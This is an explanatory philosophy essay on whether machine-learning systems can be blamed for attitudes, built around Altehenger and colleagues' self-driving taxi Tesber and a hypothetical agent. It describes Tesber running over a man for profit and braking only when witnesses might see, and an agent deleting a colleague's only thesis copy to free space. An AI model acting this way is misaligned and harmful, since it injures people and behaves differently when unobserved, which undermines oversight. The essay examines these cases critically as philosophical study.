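# Blame and the attitudes expressed by machine-learning systems

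## What blame for an attitude is, and how a trained system comes to act

People blame one another for the harm they do and for the attitudes behind it, such as cruelty or lack of care. Philosophers have written a good deal about blame for attitudes since the 1960s. More recently, some have asked whether it could apply to a machine-learning system, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data and feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer.

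In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) illustrate one kind of blame with two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because somebody pushed her, Babila because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally either way, but you would probably think Babila cruel and disapprove of what she did, and you wouldn't judge Abegail that way. Altehenger and colleagues call this combination of a bad opinion of the agent and disapproval of the act "attributability blame", and it doesn't require anger or resentment. They argue that some AI systems are proper targets of it, and their main case is a self-driving taxi that runs a man over to save time.

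### Quality of will

The idea behind the foot example comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if they did it by accident while trying to help you, but you will feel a resentment that you would not feel if it were an accident. Strawson thought resentment is a response to the quality of the other person's will, which may be good will, ill will or indifference. Gratitude is likewise appropriate when someone meant to benefit you, but not when the benefit was a side effect of some other plan. Indignation is resentment on another person's behalf, and guilt is its counterpart when the failing is one's own. Strawson thought all these reactions rest on a demand that people show each other some degree of regard.

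Two kinds of plea can remove resentment, which philosophers call excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "He didn't know", shows that a particular injury didn't come from a lack of regard, though we can still demand regard from the person who caused it. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", means that we can't make that demand of him. The terms come from Gary Watson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone exempt, and see him as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson wrote that you can fight such a person but cannot quarrel with him.

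Software is exempt from blame by default. Nobody needs a special reason to manage it or train it, and the burden of argument falls on whoever wants to hold it to blame. But by Strawson's standard, we can't justify the exemption merely by saying that a program's output follows from its input and internal state. Strawson argued that we never exempt people on the ground that causes determined their behaviour (if determinism is true, causes determine everyone's). We exempt them for some particular incapacity, so someone who wants to exempt a machine on the same terms has to name the incapacity.

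### Three senses of responsibility, or one

In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Watson distinguished two senses of "responsible". As Levy summarizes them in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is responsible in the attributability sense when her action expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it when others can fairly sanction her as a result. Attributability permits judgments of her character, such as that she is cruel, cowardly or generous, while accountability permits others to make demands on her and treat her adversely when she fails to meet them. Because such treatment hurts, it raises a question of fairness that merely judging someone's character does not. Watson's example is a man whose squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard for him to develop any respect for the standards that others hold him to. His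 cruelty may be real, but it may still be unfair to sanction him fully for it.

David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added a third sense. A person is answerable when others can properly ask what reasons she took to justify her conduct, and judge her by them. Answerability justifies criticising her judgement and expecting less of her in future, but not sanctioning her. One of the cases Shoemaker uses to distinguish answerability from attributability is the mother of a serial killer, who thinks her son is a worthless human being but cannot stop caring about him. Her caring reflects deeply on her, but asking her to justify it would be pointless because, in Shoemaker's view, it does not rest on reasons.

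Shoemaker distinguishes answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple. In one, George misses Martha's hints every year and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers, until she gives up on him in private disappointment. In the other, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker later gave each sense of responsibility its own object. According to a review of his book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he split quality of will into quality of character, judgement and regard, each with a pair of emotions that respond to it: disdain and admiration for character, regret and pride for judgement, and anger and gratitude for regard.

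Angela Smith (2012) rejects the division in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, arguing that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith replies that the mother's caring probably does rest on reasons, namely the history she shares with her son, since a woman who gave him up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel it. Smith admits that examples alone will not settle this point. In the golf club example, Smith holds that George is answerable in both stories but has done something much worse in the second. Nothing about George would change if Martha lost her temper over the carnations.

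Smith's most interesting argument uses obsessive-compulsive disorder to show that explaining conduct is not enough for attributability. If it were, we could judge people by the disorder, since it explains a great deal of what they do in moral situations. But someone who calls Joe a disloyal friend for not visiting Bill in hospital will withdraw the charge on learning that Joe has a severe case. Smith concludes that words like "disloyal" and "cowardly" presuppose that the person can answer for the attitude. This seems too quick, because Joe's disorder also shows that he stayed away for some reason other than not caring about Bill, and that is enough to clear him of disloyalty without any mention of answerability.

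Matthew Talbert also rejects the division. He holds that once an action is attributable to someone in the relevant way, that person is responsible for it in every sense that matters. Altehenger and colleagues list Smith with Talbert as holding that attributability is the only kind of responsibility, although Smith's own word is "answerability". Their views are close in practice, since both imply that if we can rightly call someone cruel, we can also call them to account.

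If the senses are distinct, one can hold that a machine-learning system acted callously without holding that it owes anyone an explanation, let alone that it deserves punishment. If Smith is right, calling the system callous already treats it as something that could be asked to justify itself. Altehenger and colleagues treat the senses as distinct, and concede that their account would have implausible results otherwise.

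### Expressing an attitude, being caused by one, looking like one

Babila's act expresses her wish to hurt you. Altehenger and colleagues take their test for this from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). A bad desire, or the lack of a good one, has to explain the act "through rationalization", which means roughly that the act has to make sense as a way of getting what the agent wants. Stepping on your foot makes sense in that way for someone who wants you in pain. It would not be enough for the wish to have caused the act.

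Suppose a man detests his neighbour. When he sees her from his balcony, his hands shake with loathing, and the flowerpot he is holding slips and lands on her foot. His ill will caused the injury, but the accident does not express that ill will, since he didn't drop the pot to injure her or because he didn't mind injuring her. We may well still think badly of him for the loathing.

Other conduct has no relevant attitude behind it but has the same effects as conduct that does. Abegail's stumble is one example. A more serious one is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Someone who saw only the doses might have suspected cruelty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the causes included software errors, inadequate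 testing and poor follow-up of accident reports. The machine was not cruel, though some of the people involved may have been negligent.

### Fitting blame and useful blame

Some philosophers have justified blame by its results. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward so that doing so achieves its goal, and J. J. C. Smart defended a related view in 1961. Strawson objected that good results are not the right sort of basis for blame as people understand it. A more concrete worry is that, in exceptional cases, the best results might come from blaming someone everyone concerned knows is innocent.

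Blame is fitting when it is correct about its target, that is, when the target is blameworthy. Similarly, fear is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous, and amusement at a joke is fitting when the joke is funny. Whether blame is fitting is separate from whether it is useful. Scolding a toddler for biting may reduce the biting though the toddler is not to blame, and a dead tyrant is a fitting target though blaming him will not improve him. Altehenger and colleagues accept that blaming something that is not blameworthy could be justified overall, for example if it served as a useful protest, but they hold that there would still be something wrong with it.

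How much must be true of a target for blame to be fitting depends on what the blame represents as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers Gideon Rosen's account, on which resentment includes the thought that the other person deserves to suffer, and Jada Strabbing's, on which it includes the thought that the person could have acted with a better will. Disapproval of a cruel act need not involve either thought. So something could be a fitting target of disapproval but not of resentment, and Altehenger and colleagues want to leave this possibility open for machines.

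### How training produces a policy

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, pieces of about a word or less, and the function then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For a given text, these probabilities depend on the function's weights, billions of numbers that start out more or less random.

Training begins with prediction. A program feeds the model some text that people have already written, for instance "she stepped on his foot because she was", and looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose the word was "pushed" and the model gave it 0.2. The program scores the error, or loss, as minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a tiny change would shrink the loss, and the program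 moves every weight a little that way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is a weight, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ a small step size. Afterwards "pushed" might get 0.21, for a loss of 1.56. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters the rules of grammar, or the fact that people who are pushed tend to stumble. Whatever helps prediction has to end up in the weights.

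At this stage the model will continue a letter in the tone it began in, whether cruel or kind. The flowerpot example is relevant again. The malice of the people who wrote cruel letters helped cause the model's cruel sentences, and those sentences look just like theirs. Neither fact is enough to show that the model has any malice of its own to express.

Developers then narrow the behaviour down. They usually train the model on sample replies of the kind they want, which is the same prediction exercise on hand-picked text. After that comes reward. The model generates several replies to one request, and something scores them: human raters, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In the simplest version of the method, each weight then changes in proportion to

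$$(R - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial w}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a reply $y$ to a request $x$, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward for that request, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the reply. Replies that scored above the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely. The reward is a number that the training program uses to change the weights that produced the reply. In the ordinary set-up, the model never gets this number as an input.

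The same method also trains systems that don't work with text. Altehenger and colleagues describe a computer game character meant to please a human player. When the player gives positive feedback, the character becomes more likely to behave similarly in similar situations. A driving system could learn to steer and brake this way. In every case, training produces a policy, a learned rule that turns inputs into actions or text.

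Usefulness is a poor test of blame for machines. A developer who gives rude replies a low reward will get fewer of them, and that is close to Schlick's account of responsibility. If openness to such influence were enough for responsibility, nearly any program that learns from reward would qualify, including one that has learned to play Pong. Schlick could answer that he meant giving an agent a motive, and that a reward in training only alters the system. But then we need to know whether the system has motives, which is a separate question from what blame achieves.

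### What happens in use

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after its developer releases it, whereas the game character keeps learning as it plays. A user's complaint does not change the weights, although the developer may collect complaints and train a later version on them. Earlier remarks in a conversation affect later ones because the input for each new token includes the conversation so far. When a model appears to remember someone from last month, a program has normally stored notes and added them to the input.

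Thousands of conversations can run at the same time on the same weights, and each one is an instance. The persona is the character a user meets in an instance, with its name and typical manner. Developers shape it through training and through instructions at the top of the input. Software usually picks each token partly at random, in line with the probabilities, so two instances with identical inputs can act differently.

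A language-model agent is a model of this kind inside a loop. At each step, a surrounding program builds an input from the developer's instructions, the user's task, a list of available tools (such as web search or a command line) and a log of everything so far. The model generates text, often some working-out followed by a command in a fixed format. The program runs the command, adds the result to the log and feeds the longer log back in. The loop repeats until the model generates a final message or the program reaches some limit. Engineers call a system autonomous when it can carry out complex tasks like this without a person stepping in. Moral philosophers use the word roughly to mean that someone acts on authentic thoughts and motives of their own, and a system that is autonomous in the engineering sense is not necessarily autonomous in this one.

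Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared computer. The agent's first command lists the largest folders, and the log now shows that the largest belongs to a colleague and holds the only copy of her thesis. In its reasoning, the model generates a sentence to the effect that this is somebody's thesis and that deleting it would free enough space. The model then generates the command to delete the folder, and the program runs it.

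A person who did this would be callous, and we could fittingly blame them for it. Whether we could fittingly blame the agent depends on four questions. Is there an attitude here (a lack of concern for the colleague like the one a person might have), or just a policy that yields the same commands? If there is an attitude, does it belong to the model, this one instance, or the persona? Did the deletion manifest that attitude, or did the command have another source, such as a mistaken assumption that a backup existed? And if the deletion did manifest indifference, is that enough for blame, or must the agent also be able to understand what was wrong with the deletion?

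## The view that a system can act from ill will or indifference

If a person deleted the only copy of a colleague's thesis to free up disk space, we would call that person indifferent to the colleague. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some machines can be indifferent in this way, and that we can fittingly disapprove of them for it. They mean machines that already exist or probably will soon, such as self-driving cars, healthcare robots and combat drones.

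### The two taxi drivers

Travis drives an SUV taxi and cares only about making as much money as possible. He has learned that he earns most by driving fast. Obeying traffic rules usually helps too, though not always when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't get round him, and stopping or turning back would mean a long delay. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is about, so Travis drives over the man.

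Tesber is a self-driving SUV taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximize profit. It has learned the same things about speed and traffic rules, and it monitors its passengers and surroundings. On a similar night, in a similar lane, it detects a man lying in the road, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to achieve its goal, and does so.

Altehenger and colleagues hold that Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations. If that is enough for Travis, it should be enough for Tesber, unless the two differ in some relevant way. The obvious candidate is that Travis literally doesn't care about the man, whereas "doesn't care" is only a metaphor when we say it of a car. In most of the paper, they try to show that the phrase is literal for the car too.

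They need such an argument, because the comparison alone proves little. Their description of Tesber uses words like "infers" and "goal", which make it sound like Travis from the start. An engineer might instead report that the route planner gives every manoeuvre a cost in money. For hitting a pedestrian, the cost is the likely fines and repairs multiplied by the chance that anyone finds out. In an unlit lane this came to less than the cost of reversing, so the planner selected the route straight ahead. This sounds more like an appalling design fault than ruthlessness, but both descriptions could be true of the same car.

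### The argument and its main principle

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if its lack of an intrinsic desire for what is right explains the act, by making sense of it.
2. Tesber has intrinsic desires, that is, it wants some things for their own sake.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, which is part of what is right.
4. This lack explains why Tesber ran the man over.
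5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

The claim that a machine can have desires at all depends on what desires are, and we can grant it for now.

The opening premise is half of a principle from Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire*. On their view, caring about something means desiring it intrinsically, and indifference to it means lacking that desire. An agent can be blameworthy for an act explained either by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate the first case with a combat drone. Its only intrinsic desire in combat is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets, so its killings express ill will. Tesber has nothing against the man in the lane and would have driven the same way if the lane had been empty. Like Travis, it falls under the second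 half of the principle.

The principle distinguishes the complete right from the partial right. The complete right depends on which moral theory is true. If act utilitarianism is true, the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and to desire the complete right is to desire to maximize happiness. The desire also has to be for the right thing "correctly conceptualized". Suppose someone wants only to obey a radio preacher, who happens always to recommend whatever will produce the most happiness. This listener will act rightly by utilitarian standards but doesn't desire the right in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense.

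A desire for the partial right is a desire for something we have some moral reason to do, even if other reasons can outweigh it. Likely examples include relieving suffering, telling the truth and avoiding killing. This makes the argument about Tesber much easier to make, since nearly every moral theory implies that there is a reason not to kill people. Tesber's only intrinsic desire on the road is for profit. It usually obeys traffic rules that keep pedestrians alive, but only because obeying them is profitable.

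We can be sure of this only because Altehenger and colleagues invented Tesber and could say what it wants. Developers of a real taxi would presumably penalize collisions heavily in training, and it wouldn't be obvious whether that had produced a desire to avoid killing people or merely a policy that avoids collisions.

Other philosophers set stricter conditions for caring than Arpaly and Schroeder do. Shoemaker identifies it with a disposition to have certain emotions, and Chandra Sripada with a complex motivational state closely tied to a person's judgements about what is worth doing. T. M. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert base quality of will directly on such judgements. Altehenger and colleagues leave these accounts aside because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make judgements about value. They admit that the desire-based principle is controversial and that they have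 not fully defended it. So a reader who thinks real indifference requires a capacity for feeling can accept everything they say about Tesber's desires and still reject their conclusion.

Their version also simplifies the original. Arpaly and Schroeder wrote that a person is blameworthy "to the extent that" the act manifests the bad desire or the missing good one, which allows for degrees. A taxi might want to avoid killing people, but so weakly that it would still run the man over if stopping cost £6. Altehenger and colleagues explain in a footnote that the missing desire should always be read as a sufficiently strong one.

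### Why missing rain explains a failed crop

The premise that a missing desire explains the killing is the most interesting one, because it is hard to say when something that isn't there explains something that happened. A natural test is to ask whether things would have gone differently if it had been there. Arpaly and Schroeder show that this is too easy to pass. Consider two explanations of a bad harvest:

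- The crops failed because the rains did not arrive.
- The crops failed because no aliens came to Earth and made every living thing immortal.

The crops would have survived if either the rains or the aliens had come, but nobody would accept the aliens' absence as an explanation for the crops' failure.

Arpaly and Schroeder therefore add that the absent thing must make a difference in nearby possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and it is nearby if it differs little from the actual one. Slightly different weather would have brought the rain, but no small change would have brought the aliens. The philosopher James Woodward has a similar condition for omissions. On his view, someone's failure to give a patient a drug causes the patient's death only if there was a "serious possibility" that this person would give the drug and the patient would survive as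 a result. This is presumably why we would say that the nurse on the ward let the patient die, but wouldn't say it of a stranger in another country who also failed to give the drug.

For Tesber, then, there must be nearby worlds in which it has an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, and in those worlds it must not run the man over. The second condition is easily met if we grant that Tesber can have desires and that this one would be strong enough. As for the first, Altehenger and colleagues point out that Tesber's designers could have given it the desire, provided that its general design was flexible enough. It could also have acquired the desire by learning in a different environment.

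One objection to Altehenger and colleagues' view is that it blames too much. Dogs, pigs, rattlesnakes and small children all seem to want things for their own sake and to lack intrinsic desires for what is right, but it is implausible that they are all blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a dog or a toddler could not easily have had a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people, because its biology rules this out. The lack of that desire therefore doesn't explain what a dog or toddler does, just as the lack of aliens doesn't explain the harvest. Machines have no similar limit on what they can desire.

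If all this is right, it is fitting to think Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, though its designers and users may also be blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues think this conclusion could help with the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine does serious harm and nobody had enough control or knowledge to be responsible for it. But they say it can fill the gap only for people looking for someone responsible in the attributability sense, not for those who want to know whom to punish.

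Altehenger and colleagues also think that disapproving of a car has some point. By doing so, we make it clear that we don't accept what it did, show which values we are committed to, and may start a conversation with other people about whether the conduct was wrong. Readers who still find the conclusion absurd can treat the paper as an argument that either Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blame is false or some very influential theories of desire are, which Altehenger and colleagues say would also be interesting.

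### Can a designer's options make a machine blameworthy?

Suppose two firms build identical taxis with identical software. Engineers at the first firm had a program ready that would have given the taxi a strong desire to avoid killing people, but they left it out to save money. The second firm worked in isolation, and its engineers would have needed decades of research to write such a program. Each taxi runs over a man in a dark lane. By the nearby-worlds test, the lack of this desire explains what the first taxi did but not what the second did, so only the first taxi is blameworthy.

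That can't be right if blame is a response to what conduct shows about the agent, because the two killings show exactly the same thing about the two taxis. The difference between the firms is relevant to blaming the engineers, not the taxis.

The result also fits badly with how Altehenger and colleagues answer the objection that a machine's makers engineered its character. They reply that a ruthless agent is ruthless wherever the ruthlessness came from. If the source doesn't matter, it would be odd for it to matter how easily somebody could have prevented the ruthlessness.

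The test has similar trouble with people. Suppose Travis was born with a brain that would have left him without concern for others however he was raised. Then there are no nearby worlds in which he cares about the man in the lane, so on this test his indifference doesn't explain the killing. The test would blame an ordinary selfish driver who might have turned out better, but not this Travis. Perhaps it would be unfair to sanction him, but the question is whether he is ruthless, and he seems more thoroughly ruthless than the ordinary driver. Altehenger and colleagues themselves note that many prominent theorists think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense.

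It is also unclear whether the test exempts dogs and toddlers. Breeders and trainers have options too. If a guard dog kills a child, the breeder may well have been able to choose gentler parents, or the trainer to raise it to be gentle with children. Altehenger and colleagues could answer that even a gentle dog doesn't desire to avoid killing people, since it has no concept of killing. That is plausible, but then the dog is exempt because it lacks the concept, whatever options the breeder had. Toddlers are even harder to exempt, because the desires for the partial right include the desire to relieve suffering, and plenty of toddlers try to comfort a crying brother or sister. When a toddler bites her brother, a world in which she cared more about his pain doesn't seem at all remote.

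Suppose a thermostat switches on a boiler with a blocked flue, and carbon monoxide kills the family asleep upstairs. The thermostat had no desire to avoid killing people. Its designer could easily have connected it to a carbon monoxide sensor, which would have kept the boiler off. If the ease of such a change is what makes the taxi indifferent, then the thermostat is indifferent too.

This objection has two good replies. The first is that adding a sensor to a thermostat doesn't give it the missing desire to avoid killing people. The second is that the lack of that desire has to explain the act by rationalizing it, which Arpaly and Schroeder understand as something like maximizing the expected satisfaction of the agent's intrinsic desires. If Tesber wants only profit, running the man over makes sense as a way of getting it, and would stop making sense if Tesber also strongly wanted not to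 kill. A thermostat that wants nothing has no such reason to switch on the boiler. The second reply also covers a taxi that hits someone because it has no brakes. The lack of brakes explains the collision, and a designer could have fitted them, but their absence doesn't make the collision a better way of getting anything.

Both replies assume that a thermostat is too simple to have desires and that the taxi is not. They depend heavily on this premise, which we granted at the start, because the nearby-worlds test doesn't exclude the thermostat from blame. Altehenger and colleagues also describe the nearby-worlds condition as necessary for explanation and leave the other conditions to theorists of causation, so passing the test doesn't establish that the missing desire explains the killing.

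The argument would be stronger if we measured what is nearby by how much of the agent itself would have to change, rather than by what the people around it could have done. Tesber already detects the man, tells him apart from a suitcase, predicts what will happen if it drives on, and compares how bad the outcomes would be. Changing a single number, the weight it gives to his life, might make it stop, whereas a rattlesnake would need something close to a new mind. Altehenger and colleagues hint at this measure when they remark on the flexibility of Tesber's design.

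On this measure the two firms' taxis are alike, and so is the Travis who was born without concern for others, since he fully understands that the man will die and lacks only the motive to stop. The drawback is that we need to know what the taxi represents. If its category "pedestrian" stands for something that can be hurt and killed, then only a weight is missing. If the category stands for an obstacle that brings a fine when hit, Tesber may be closer to the dog.

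Altehenger and colleagues argue that even if small children and some animals turned out to be blameworthy, this would not be a decisive objection, because attributability doesn't license punishment or other harsh treatment. This is fairly easy to accept for toddlers. Parents do say "that was mean" without thinking that the child deserves to suffer for it. It is less convincing for rattlesnakes, since calling one callous seems to add nothing to saying that it bites. People don't ordinarily blame snakes, yet Altehenger and colleagues want this to be an important, everyday kind of blame. The more widely it applies, the less we learn when somebody shows that it applies to a self-driving taxi.

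### Regard as the cost of a mistake

If indifference is a matter of weights, we might look for it in the weights directly. In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) do something like this for algorithms that make decisions about people. They argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of one group relative to another, rather than on the outcomes for each group. They place this concern in the decision-maker's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is to the decision-maker. They draw on the economist Gary Becker, who modelled prejudiced employers as acting as if hiring certain people carried an extra cost, and on Strawson's idea that we resent a lack of goodwill.

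A simple lending rule illustrates how concern could show up in a decision. Let $p$ be the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, $c_a$ the cost of wrongly approving someone who doesn't repay, and $c_r$ the cost of wrongly refusing someone who would have. Approving has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_a$, and refusing has an expected cost of $p\,c_r$. Approving is the cheaper option when

$$(1-p)\,c_a < p\,c_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_r}$$

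The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. Suppose a wrong approval costs £3,000 whoever the applicant is. If the rule also sets the cost of a wrong refusal at £3,000, the threshold is 0.5. If it sets that cost at £1,000, the threshold is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75.

Suppose a bank requires a repayment probability of at least 0.5 for one group and 0.75 for another, and an applicant from each group has a 0.6 chance of repaying. Approving either applicant has an expected cost of £1,200. Refusing the first has an expected cost of £1,800, so the bank approves the loan. Refusing the second has an expected cost of £600, so the bank refuses it. Under this rule, wrongly refusing someone in the second group counts as a third as bad as wrongly refusing someone in the first. A loan officer who thought this way would show less regard for the second group, and the people refused could reasonably resent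 it.

However, each threshold depends only on how bad a wrong approval is relative to a wrong refusal. A threshold of 0.75 would also result if wrong refusals were equally bad in both groups and wrong approvals were three times as bad in the second, perhaps because its members take out larger loans. The higher threshold could even come from greater concern for the second group, since defaulting on a loan can ruin the borrower and the lender may be especially worried about this happening to its members.

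Equal thresholds can also be unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that if errors are worse for members of one group, a separate threshold for that group can be justified and even required. Suppose people in the second group have nowhere else to borrow, so a wrong refusal does them £9,000 of harm. Their threshold should then be 3,000/12,000, or 0.25, and a bank that used 0.5 for everyone would give too little weight to that harm.

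A system may also use different thresholds for different groups for reasons unrelated to how bad anyone thinks the errors are. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined rules for deciding which defendants to detain before trial. One common standard of fairness requires that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, the same share be detained in each group. The paper shows that the best rule under this standard still uses thresholds, but that such standards generally require a different threshold for each race. Someone who saw only the thresholds might suspect prejudice even though the designers were trying to be fair.

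Concern can also show up in the probabilities instead of the threshold. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (2019), Babic and Johnson King argue that our attitudes to the costs of error, including the moral costs, can properly affect those probabilities. In one of their examples, a new neighbour, Mary, is about to start work at the local university. You have read a study in which 30% of the women who worked at universities were faculty and the rest were administrative assistants. They argue that rationality doesn't require you to think Mary 70% likely to be an assistant, because your estimate should also depend on what you thought before reading the study, and rationality leaves you some freedom about that.

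They explain this freedom with a coin of unknown bias. A person's starting opinion works like a number of imaginary earlier tosses, which we add to the real ones. The same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose a bank has lent to eight people in some group, and five repaid. A lender who starts as if one earlier borrower had repaid and one had defaulted estimates the chance of repayment at 6/10, or 0.60. A lender who starts as if seven had repaid and three had defaulted estimates it at 12/18, or about 0.67. If both lenders use a threshold of 0.65 for everyone, the first refuses the group's next applicant and the second approves, a difference that comparing only their thresholds would not reveal.

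Indifference can also be hard to distinguish from indecision. In *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) consider a teacher whose student says that a classmate sexually assaulted her. The teacher feels a duty to defer to the victim and a duty to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, and doesn't know how to weigh them. Their model implies that people who are as uncertain as possible about such questions often act like people who are indifferent to the moral costs. A programmer might leave the threshold at 0.5 after agonizing over how to compare wrong refusals with wrong approvals and giving up, or without ever having thought about it.

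Tesber shows another limit of this approach. It would run over anybody in that lane, so it has no less concern for one group than for another, and an account of relative concern finds nothing unfair in it. But we can still use the arithmetic to describe its indifference. Suppose it detects a shape in the road that might be a person or might be a bin bag. Let $c_b$ be the cost of braking for a bag and $c_h$ the cost of hitting a person. By the same reasoning as before, it should brake when the probability of a person is greater than

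$$\frac{c_b}{c_b + c_h}$$

If braking unnecessarily costs £10 and hitting a person in front of witnesses costs £100,000 in fines and lost business, Tesber brakes whenever the probability that someone is in the road exceeds about 1 in 10,000, and it looks like a very careful driver. With no witnesses, $c_h$ falls to zero and the threshold rises to 1, which no probability can exceed, so Tesber never brakes. A taxi that gave weight to the person in the road would still brake when nobody was watching. Tesber's dependence on witnesses seems a better sign of indifference than anything its designers could have done, because it concerns what the taxi's own policy responds to.

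### Whose regard is it?

Altehenger and colleagues read Babic and Johnson King as holding that some decision-making algorithms can themselves display care, and so have a quality of will. On this reading, an algorithm doesn't make value judgements as people do, but it can have "tendencies to regard certain things as having evaluative significance". Babic and Johnson King think that resentment and indignation can be appropriate, whereas Altehenger and colleagues defend only disapproval and a low opinion of the machine. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King also think that Arpaly and Schroeder's principle cannot apply to the algorithms they discuss. Altehenger and colleagues do apply the principle, but only to fuller systems such as Tesber.

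A rule can have a threshold without having any regard of its own for the people it affects. A smoke alarm goes off at a low concentration of smoke because its makers thought that missing a fire would be much worse than waking people up over burnt toast. The setting reflects the makers' concern for the people asleep in the house. Likewise, if a bank manager dislikes some group and sets a rule's threshold to 0.75 for that reason, the lack of regard is the manager's. The rule only applies the threshold, so an applicant who resented the rule would have the wrong target.

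The case is less clear when nobody chose the thresholds. Suppose a bank trains a system to maximize its profits. The system learns that people in one group take their savings to another bank when they are wrongly refused, while people in a second group mostly stay because no other bank will accept them. A wrong refusal therefore costs the bank less in the second group, and the system ends up with a threshold of 0.5 for the first group and 0.75 for the second. Perhaps nobody at the bank wanted this or even knew about it. The staff may have been careless in not checking, but that is a different fault from treating people's lack of alternatives as a reason to refuse them.

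A banker who deliberately worked this way would be callous, and here the pattern exists only in the trained policy, so it is the best candidate for a regard, or lack of regard, that belongs to the system and not to its designers. But the policy's costs are the bank's losses, and it gives no weight to how applicants in either group fare, so the gap between the thresholds doesn't measure a difference in concern for them. If the system has any attitude to these people, it is the one Tesber has to the man in the lane, and whether we can call it an attitude depends on whether the system really wants the profit.

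## The view that such systems have no attitudes to express

Wanting profit seems to require inner states that are about something, and so does being indifferent to a man in the road, which means failing to consider him when you could have. Some philosophers deny that machines have any such states of their own. If they are right, calling Tesber callous is the same kind of error as calling an avalanche callous, so nobody needs to settle whether Tesber really wants the profit.

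Most sceptics write about language models, so the agent that deleted a colleague's thesis is a better example than the taxi. Before deleting the folder, the model generated a sentence identifying it as somebody's thesis. That sentence would be damning if a person had written it, but on the sceptical view it isn't evidence of any thought.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states "intentionality" (the word has no special connection with intending to do something). If you look into a yard and think there is a dog in it, your thought is about a dog, and you are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people built the thermometer and read it that way, and when the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. Your thought has original, or intrinsic, intentionality,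 while the reading has only derived intentionality.

Both examples come from Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, who puts language models in the same class as the thermometer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can have commitments.
2. Having commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent with both has free will in the sense relevant to responsibility.
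4. Language models have neither, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A person who deliberately deceives someone expresses a commitment, however bad, and can later defend or repudiate it, whereas a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure expresses none. On this account, free will requires acting for reasons and regarding what one does as one's own, but it doesn't require that actions be uncaused.

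The argument that language models have no attitudes to express starts from how they work. Training teaches them which token tends to follow which, and Keshet holds that this gives them no grasp of meaning. Two older arguments support this claim. John Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them, and Stevan Harnad argued that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning except what we read into them. On this view, models that write out their reasoning first also lack understanding, because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and never recognise a reason as a reason.

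Another argument concerns the random choice of tokens, which Keshet says "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to deleting the folder and 0.3 to asking the user whether a backup exists. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent deletes the folder if the number is below 0.7. It draws 0.62, so the agent deletes the folder and the thesis is lost. If it had drawn 0.85, the agent would have asked. The model is the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how the deletion could reveal its character when it could also have produced a considerate question.

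That is right, but the probabilities are not random. Whether a model gives the deletion a probability of 0.7 or 0.0001 is a lasting fact about the model. If a man tossed a coin to decide whether to delete a colleague's only copy of her thesis, we would blame him for leaving it to a coin. Software can also always take the most probable token instead of sampling, and Keshet would not count the resulting model as an agent either. So the point about sampling answers anyone who mistakes variety for free choice, but it doesn't show that a model has no attitudes.

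The description of training is also incomplete. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the prediction stage but not of the reward stage, where the model learns from its own replies. The trained model therefore reflects more than how people write. This doesn't give it commitments, but we can't rule them out just by saying that it has learned correlations in text.

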